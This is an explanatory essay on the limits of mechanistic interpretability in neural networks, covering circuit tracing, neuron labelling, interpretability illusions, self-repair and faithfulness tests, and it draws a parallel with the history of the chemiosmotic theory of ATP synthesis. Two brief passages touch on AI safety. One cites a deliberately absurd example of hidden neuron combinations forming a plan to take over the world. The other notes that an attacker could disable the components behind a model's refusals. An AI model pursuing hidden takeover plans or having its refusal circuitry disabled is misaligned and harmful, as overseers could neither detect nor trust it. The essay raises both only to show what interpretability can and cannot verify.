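One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, which in Python can be single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the output. The circuit could still do the task after the researchers disabled the rest of the model, and the model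 could not do it without the circuit.

This account has everything a mechanistic explanation needs, but the behaviour it explains is about as simple as a language model's behaviour can be. Circuits for harder tasks, such as tracking what type of value a variable holds, were larger, and Gao and colleagues could only partly explain them.

Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They report early results from a method for linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. If that method doesn't work at scale, their circuits will explain only sparse models that nobody deploys.

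### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers about models it had trained in the ordinary way. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Their main tool is a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time, but it learns to predict the output of the model's neurons from their input rather than reconstruct the activity it is given. Researchers can then substitute it for the neurons and follow the computation from feature to feature. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features.

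The substitute only roughly reproduces the original model. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version that used the best transcoder chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copied the original model's attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on every other, and added error terms to supply whatever the features had missed. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the original output. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

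The method then draws a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A weaker route runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

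This is good evidence that the model works out the state on its way to the answer, which an observer could not have learned from the word "Austin". But the published cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These were mostly short prompts they had chosen themselves, and understanding a graph for a few dozen words could take several hours. Even the successful graphs cover only part of the computation. They also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are copied from the original model.

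The figure of a quarter means that researchers found an informative partial account for about one prompt in four, not that they understand a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the accounts are partial, these graphs are mechanism sketches, although well-tested ones.

### Putting names to neurons

The most optimistic recent claim is that most individual neurons in modern networks are fairly easy to understand. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He also rejects some of the best-known evidence for superposition, which he had helped to collect.

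Cammarata begins with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron detects V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. He also withdraws the claim that the network hides its car feature among dog neurons, because he finds no later neuron that reads the combination back out. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

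He believes that most neurons with several apparent meanings acquired them through a process he calls recursive generalisation. During training, one neuron in a language model learned to respond first to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last inputs look unrelated.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the language model GPT-2. He now finds that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does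 not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. The output of a neuron in GPT-2 never falls far below zero, so only its positive side matters much. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, and the result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each sign can occur on different kinds of text. A neuron that was strongly positive on stories about shipwrecks and strongly negative on tax advice would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two unrelated jobs.

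The 1.7, 70 and 90 per cent figures measure different things, so they do not show a rise on one scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz also points out on his blog, thezvi. In 2023 the researchers had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each piece of a text. For 1.7 per cent of neurons, these predictions accounted for about half or more of the variation in activity. Having one main meaning is a different and probably easier test. A neuron could clearly be about shipwrecks even if its exact activity on each word were hard to predict. The 90 per cent figure also comes from another model and counts poles instead of neurons. Better tools have surely helped, but these figures do not measure how much.

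How "one meaning" is defined affects the results far more than the sample size does, as Cammarata himself says. With 500 neurons chosen at random, the margin of error is only about four percentage points. His figures depend on how much of a neuron's weaker activity he examines, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

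### What later studies found

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are divided into many groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, its loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

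They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. A passage about the Titanic is easy to tell from a random web page, and a comparison with passages about other ships would better test how exact the description is. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activity word by word. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

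The small rise in loss is also of limited use for judging safety. Loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations could depend entirely on the weak activity the researchers removed and hardly affect the loss.

A group outside Goodfire, posting for the first time on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test of weak activity on 23 open models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model must keep for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Anyone following a computation has to track all the neurons it needs, so by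 this measure larger models are harder to explain.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model Goodfire studied keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 per cent without it. The group plans to test the claim about 90 per cent of poles by labelling neurons itself, but had not published any results by the end of November 2026.

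Two other studies support studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and uses neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. It finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in the study adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The number of meanings counted for this neuron depends on whether a researcher examines its output, which has one meaning, or its inputs, which have two.

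### Why a list of names is not a mechanism

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability," according to IBTimes UK. The outlet also reports that he finds the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose. A chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" gives that complaint some support, since a patient researcher could probably link many unrelated inputs in a similar way.

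His other objection would apply even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world, which neither label would reveal. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and there are far more combinations of three or more.

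Cammarata partly agrees. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he writes that he now sees a neuron less as a detector of things and more as a gate that controls what passes through a region of the network. He also expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as in a crossword. This prediction is plausible, and Tigges and colleagues have begun to trace how neurons drive one another, but the 90 per cent figure is not evidence for it.

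In the terms philosophers use for mechanisms, Cammarata's audit identifies many of the parts and describes some of what each one does, but it covers much less of how they are organised. It also covers only neurons, whereas the circuit that picks out "Mary" in GPT-2 consists of 26 attention heads. A researcher could correctly name every neuron in that model and still not know how it produces "Mary" rather than "John".

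## How an explanation of a network can be wrong

Explanations of neural networks can be wrong about the parts they describe, even when they look convincing. This is a separate problem from incompleteness, because a mechanism sketch can have gaps and still be right about the parts it describes. Some explanations have failed when researchers changed the test text, the method of removing a component, or the random numbers used to start training.

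### A pattern that vanished on other data

The usual way to name a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

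The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. In the Quora data, they were questions about what a particular song meant. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these sources would have given the neuron a clear name that was wrong for the other two.

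Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random samples. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the random samples. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

The study also included random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Nobody had reason to think these meant anything, yet both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of their top sentences. One cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that score highest on a direction will probably be alike even if the direction has no meaning. In another dataset, the top sentences for the same direction will probably share a different pattern. Any claim that most neurons have one main meaning therefore needs a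 comparison with random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several sources of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less likely to mislead because each promotes one particular next token and the examples for each come from at least two collections. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron was most active only in certain contexts. Testing on more sources reveals that a pattern fails only if one of them contains text on which it fails.

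### Information that the network does not use

Probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, can mislead in another way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train a probe at each layer of BERT to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Every probe did much better than guessing, which many people would take as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

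The researchers then made 100 copies of BERT with random weights and trained probes on those. The random copies had learned nothing about sentiment, but probes on the trained network did not do significantly better at any layer, although the gap grew in the later ones. A random network still passes on its input in scrambled form, so a word such as "dreadful" leaves a trace in the activations that a probe can learn to detect from labelled examples. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on the middle layers of the trained network did clearly better than those on the random copies, so training had added something.

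Even information that training has added may play no part in a network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021. One found that models encode properties of language that their task does not require. The other found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the property it detects matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

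An intervention can test whether the network uses the information. This matters a great deal to a developer who hopes to prevent a behaviour by deleting the information, but little to one who only wants a warning of it.

### Interventions that mislead

Interventions can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the one removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

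Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

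Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who judged the head only by the effect of removing it would estimate its contribution at 0.2, less than half the true figure.

Rushing and Nanda did this for every head in Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a million tokens of its training text. They found self-repair in many heads, and in other models too. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a head that had been helping. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to their results.

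Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Just before it calculates its scores, a model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no other components after it:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

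Suppose the original score is 10, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair.

Removing a part can also exaggerate its importance. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region. If researchers destroy the same region permanently, the birds soon recover their song. Suddenly silencing the region had disturbed other regions that depended on it, so the immediate effect did not reliably show what the region itself did.

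The result also depends on how parts of the network are removed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Researchers have to choose, for example, whether to remove a whole component or one of its connections, and what to put in place of the missing output.

A head outside the proposed circuit might output 5 on every sentence under study, plus or minus 1 depending on the names. Replacing that output with zero removes all of it, while replacing it with the average, 5, removes only the information about the names. If the rest of the model depends on the constant 5 to produce ordinary English, the circuit will fail the test that uses zero and pass the one that uses the average. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers'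 method as well as the circuit, because the method determines what the circuit has to do.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored circuits in two ways. The strict test kept only the connections in the circuit. The lenient test also kept every other outgoing connection from the components where those connections start, and it made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. For the same reason, the faithfulness score of the GPT-2 circuit that picks out "Mary" also depends on the test used.

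### Several explanations that fit equally well

Different explanations of the same network may all pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

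Méloux and colleagues first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

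These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. But both candidates passed a strict causal test in the same network, so passing it cannot show which algorithm the network uses. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to the systems people use. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should explain why.

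An explanation of one network can also be wrong about a similar one. One of the best-understood networks does clock arithmetic by trigonometry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock and reports that networks with a similar structure often learn another, the Pizza. Both methods place the numbers around a circle. To add two numbers, the Clock multiplies the coordinates of their points, while the Pizza averages them to get the point halfway between.

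On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. So do 8 and 8, whose midpoint is 8 itself, at the other end of the same line through the centre. The line on which the midpoint falls therefore determines the sum. This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A second copy of the method that arranges the numbers differently can handle these pairs, and the networks often ran several imperfect copies in parallel.

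Explanations of a single network can also change by chance. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders differing only in their seed can learn substantially different features from the same model and data.

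To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, a generous standard. About 52 per cent of an autoencoder's 16,384 features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to around 8 per cent. The unstable features were less important on average. Removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one.

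### When different accounts agree at a higher level

One reply to these findings is that explanations can differ in detail and still agree about what matters. For example, two surveyors can map the same field with no axes in common, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west.

Gerasimov and colleagues find something like this with unstable features. The individual directions change from seed to seed, but together they span much the same region, or subspace, of the activation space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it up differently each time. In GPT-2, however, the shared region takes up about 60 per cent of the available dimensions by their measure, so researchers can learn little from it about which concepts it contains. They also caution that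 some unstable features may arise in other ways.

The Clock and the Pizza also have a common description. A pair of positions on two circles corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the Pizza's discs are flattened projections of the same torus the Clock uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one.

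The best evidence for this reply in language models comes from Makou and colleagues. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for continuing a repeated sequence, where the model should follow "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Circuits found with rare tokens contained more connections than circuits found with common ones, which suggested that the models handled rare tokens differently, but the extra connections helped with every kind of token. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also built small models that used different components for two different rules, and their method detected the difference. It could have missed finer differences, such as those between features inside one component.

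Whether agreement at a higher level is enough depends on the question. The shared description of the Clock and the Pizza explains how either network can add. But an engineer can't use it to predict which pairs of numbers are most likely to cause errors, because a single copy of the Pizza, unlike the Clock, is weak on opposite numbers. Similarly, two accounts of why a model refuses dangerous requests might agree on the outline but disagree on which component an attacker could disable, which is the detail that matters for a security decision.

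### Random controls and a sequence of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested so many small regions of the salmon's brain that some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper recommends a similar check for AI, which is to apply the same method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. The researchers repeat this for many copies and calculate:

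p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 of them match, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, and the finding is not convincing. A test with only 20 copies can reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related check on their autoencoders, using a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

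A random control cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. The paper recommends using more varied interventions to tell them apart. Suppose two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only one of the copies, whichever it is, reproduces the output perfectly. But if we set the first copy to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only the second copy cannot explain. Doing the same to the second copy rules out the circuit with only the first, leaving the circuit with both. Where no such test is available, the paper says researchers should report all the remaining explanations rather than choose one arbitrarily.

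Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions for moving from an observation to a mechanism. Suppose a researcher claims that a particular attention head makes a model refuse requests for help with weapons. Their principles would lead to these questions:

- Would another reasonable way of measuring give the same result?
- Is a single head the right thing to study, or does the signal remain in the other heads without it?
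- Does the model use the information found in the head when it refuses?
- What does the head do, beyond making some difference to refusals?
- How does its work depend on the work of other components?
- What stays the same with other prompts or in models trained from other seeds?

The researcher may have to start again after the last answer. If the attention head differs between models but the steps of the computation are the same, the explanation should be about the steps.

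Hu and colleagues illustrate the question about organisation with an experiment on mice. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of the brain become active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in the time available. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could use the same approach to treat self-repair as evidence rather than a nuisance, since removing a network's components separately and then together can reveal which ones back each other up.

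Hu and colleagues propose this sequence and support it with earlier studies, without trying it on a new case. It clarifies which claims an experiment supports, but it doesn't establish how many prompts, seeds or interventions are enough. A researcher testing the head that seems to cause refusals would have to decide how many to use based on what could happen if the explanation were wrong.

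## A missing step in biochemistry: how cells make ATP

Cells use the energy from food to make a molecule called ATP, which is one of the basic processes of life. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, biochemists had to judge a causal account of this process while one of its steps was missing. Most of them spent years looking for a chemical compound that turned out not to exist. They then accepted a rival explanation about twenty years before anyone had seen how the enzyme at its centre works.

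### What biochemists had to explain

ATP (adenosine triphosphate) carries energy around the cell. It has a chain of three phosphate groups, and splitting off the last one releases energy that the cell can use to contract a muscle or build a protein. This leaves ADP (adenosine diphosphate) and a free phosphate. To make ATP again, the cell has to reattach a phosphate to ADP, which takes energy.

Most of that energy comes from respiration. Enzymes break down food, and electrons from it pass along a series of proteins, called the respiratory chain, to oxygen. In animals and plants, the chain sits in the inner membrane of mitochondria, small compartments inside the cell. The British biochemist Peter Mitchell estimated in his Nobel lecture, *David Keilin’s Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* (1978), that organisms that use oxygen get about 95 per cent of their energy this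 way.

By the 1940s biochemists had an incomplete sketch of the mechanism. They knew that respiration led to ATP, but not how the energy got from the electrons to the ADP.

### The search for an intermediate

An obvious model was glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar without oxygen, which also produces ATP. In glycolysis, the cell first makes a high-energy compound that contains phosphate, and an enzyme then transfers this phosphate to ADP. In 1953 the biochemist Bill Slater proposed that respiration also stores its energy in an intermediate compound. In simplified form, with X for the unknown part and ~ for a high-energy bond, the last step would be:

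X~P + ADP → X + ATP

Nobody knew what X was, so it was a filler term. The hypothesis was still reasonable, because it extended a known mechanism to a similar problem and gave biochemists something definite to look for. Scorzato, in *The oxidative phosophorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, cites a count of at least seventeen claims, published between 1956 and 1972, to have isolated the intermediate. None survived closer inspection. Mitchell, who was not a neutral observer, described the field as "littered with the smouldering conceptual remains of numerous exploded energy-rich chemical intermediates".

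Some researchers studied the properties of the intermediate before anyone had found it. In *The malate–aspartate shuttle (Borst cycle)*, a former student of Slater's recalls testing whether respiration needed phosphate even when it was not producing ATP, which would be evidence about whether the intermediate contained phosphate. The student treated rat-liver mitochondria with dinitrophenol, an "uncoupler", which stops ATP production while respiration continues. The mitochondria still needed phosphate to use glutamate as fuel, and *Nature* promptly published the result. But the experiment could not reveal the intermediate's composition, because the intermediate did not exist.

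The failed searches did not refute Slater's hypothesis, because the intermediate might have been too unstable or too scarce to isolate. But as Scorzato points out, each failure required a further assumption about why no one had found the compound.

### Mitchell's alternative

In 1961 Mitchell proposed that there was no such intermediate. He suggested that the respiratory chain moves protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane as electrons pass along it. Few protons can leak back through the membrane itself, so they build up on one side. They return through an enzyme, now called ATP synthase, and this flow powers ATP production. A hydroelectric scheme stores energy in a similar way when it pumps water uphill and lets it run back through a turbine.

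Mitchell first guessed the direction of pumping wrongly, but experiments soon showed that mitochondria pump protons outwards. Two things then drive the protons back. They are more concentrated outside, and their positive charge makes the outside electrically positive compared with the inside. The proton-motive force, Δp, combines the two:

Δp = Δψ − Z × ΔpH

Here Δψ is the voltage outside minus the voltage inside, and ΔpH is the pH outside minus the pH inside. Z is about 60 millivolts at 25 °C. The pH falls by 1 each time the concentration of protons rises tenfold, so ΔpH is negative when the outside is more acidic than the inside, which increases the force.

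Suppose the outside is 150 millivolts more positive than the inside, with a pH of 7.0 outside and 7.5 inside. Then Δp = 150 − 60 × (−0.5) = 180 millivolts. A mole of protons returning through this difference releases about 17 kilojoules. Making a mole of ATP in a cell takes roughly 50 kilojoules, so about three protons must return for each molecule of ATP.

Mitchell's theory needed a respiratory chain that pumps protons, an enzyme that protons can drive, a closed membrane that keeps them from leaking back, and carriers that let other substances cross. The historian John Prebble writes that in 1961 the theory had no experimental support for its three central postulates. Mitchell counted four, but he agreed that they were almost entirely hypothetical then. He and Slater each had a how-possibly explanation, and Slater's had the advantage of resembling something biochemists already understood.

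### Testing the proton gradient

Mitchell and his colleague Jennifer Moyle soon showed that respiring mitochondria expel protons. This was what the theory predicted, but it did not settle the matter, because both of these causal accounts fit the result:

respiration → proton gradient → ATP

proton gradient ← respiration → chemical intermediate → ATP

In the second account, the gradient is a by-product. Scorzato describes how defenders of the intermediate could explain other early findings too.

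| Finding | Mitchell's explanation | Opponents' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Respiring mitochondria expel protons | The protons drive ATP production | Expelling protons is a side effect |
| Uncouplers stop ATP production and let protons through membranes | The gradient collapses | Uncouplers destroy the intermediate |
| ATP production needs an intact membrane | Protons would leak through a broken one | The enzymes need the membrane for support |

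A better test would create a gradient without the process that normally produces it. André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe did this in 1966 with spinach chloroplasts, the compartments in which plants carry out photosynthesis. Chloroplasts use light to drive electrons along their own chain and make ATP by a similar process. Macmillan's *Two Experiments Demonstrate the Chemiosmotic Mechanism* describes how the researchers soaked the membrane sacs from broken chloroplasts in acid at pH 3.8 until the insides were acidic too. They then moved the sacs to a much less acidic solution, at about pH 8, that contained ADP and phosphate. Protons flowed out of the sacs, and the sacs made ATP in the dark. By Mitchell's formula, a difference of four pH units provides 240 millivolts even with no voltage across the membrane.

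Many biochemists remained unconvinced. According to Scorzato, opponents argued that the effect might be irrelevant to how photosynthesis normally makes ATP. Their objection had some basis, because the sacs still contained their natural enzymes. If a chemical intermediate normally powered a proton pump, forcing protons backwards through the pump might produce the intermediate, which could then make ATP.

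As late as 1971, in a table that Scorzato reproduces, Slater listed eight problems for each hypothesis. The first problem for his own was that nobody had evidence that the intermediate compounds existed. He also thought it unlikely that a compound could store the roughly 71 kilojoules per mole that his hypothesis required. He objected that Mitchell's hypothesis required 370 millivolts across the membrane, which was unprecedented in any natural or artificial membrane.

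Those two objections involve the same amount of energy, since 71 kilojoules per mole split between two protons comes to about 370 millivolts. Mitchell's scheme used two protons for each ATP. With three protons and a requirement nearer 50 kilojoules per mole, the necessary voltage falls to about 170 millivolts, so the mistaken figures had made a correct theory look less plausible than it was.

### The artificial vesicles

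The biochemist Efraim Racker instead tried to rebuild the system from purified parts. In 1971 he and a colleague put respiratory enzymes and ATP synthase into vesicles, artificial bubbles of membrane, and the vesicles made ATP. But the respiratory enzymes could still have been producing an unknown intermediate.

In 1974 Racker and Walther Stoeckenius replaced the respiratory enzymes with bacteriorhodopsin, a protein from the salt-loving microbe *Halobacterium halobium*. Oesterhelt and Stoeckenius had reported in *Functions of a New Photoreceptor Membrane* (1973) that cells with this protein can maintain a proton gradient in the light even when starved. When Racker and Stoeckenius put the protein and mitochondrial ATP synthase into the same vesicles, the vesicles made ATP in the light but not in the dark. Macmillan's *Testing the chemiosmotic hypothesis* notes that the ATP synthase faced the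 opposite way from how it faces in a mitochondrion. In the light, bacteriorhodopsin pumped protons into the vesicles, and they flowed out through the ATP synthase.

These vesicles contained no respiratory chain that could make an intermediate. The pump and the enzyme also came from very different organisms, so they were unlikely to share an undiscovered compound. The proton gradient was the only plausible connection between them.

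### Why biochemists were right to accept the theory

The 1974 experiment did not logically prove Mitchell's theory. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1905 that eliminating one hypothesis cannot establish another, because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) accepts that this objection applies here. Following the philosopher Marcel Weber, it attributes the experiment's strength to the researchers' control over the contents of their test tubes. Because they had assembled the system from purified components, an unnoticed ingredient was less likely to have misled them.

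A review of Weber's *Philosophy of Experimental Biology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this explanation incomplete. The reviewer asks why researchers who doubted the relevance of Jagendorf's work in the mid-1960s were persuaded by Racker and Stoeckenius ten years later.

Scorzato argues that the chemical hypothesis had by then accumulated too many extra assumptions, and that dropping the intermediate was simpler. After 1974, defenders of the hypothesis would have had to accept that a proton gradient can drive ATP synthase, and then explain why it did not do so in mitochondria, which have both the gradient and the enzyme.

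This seems right, but the older experiments also mattered because the vesicles alone showed only that a gradient can drive the enzyme, not that it does so in a living cell. Biochemists already knew that mitochondria pump protons and that making their membranes leak stops ATP production. The vesicles made it much harder to dismiss those findings as side effects.

Biochemists had believed in the intermediate for so long partly because something had to fill the gap. They were right that energy must pass from respiration to ADP by some route, but they had no direct evidence that a compound carried it. The analogy with glycolysis gave them good reason to look for such a compound, but little reason to keep assuming it existed after so many searches had failed.

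### An enzyme nobody could yet explain

When Mitchell received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1978, biochemists still disagreed about how ATP synthase worked. In his Nobel lecture, he distinguished what the system does from how it does it. He said that his theory had won acceptance "at the physiological level, even if not at the biochemical level", and called the enzyme's mechanism "more controversial".

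Mitchell proposed that protons take part directly in the chemical reaction. Joining phosphate to ADP removes an oxygen atom, which ends up in water, and he thought the protons crossing the membrane helped remove it at the site where ATP forms. Many of his colleagues preferred an indirect mechanism, in which protons change the shape of one part of the enzyme and this movement affects a reaction elsewhere. Mitchell complained that such mechanisms were black boxes, which their supporters could adjust to fit any result. His complaint was partly fair, since nobody could yet say what the moving parts were, but the indirect view proved to be right.

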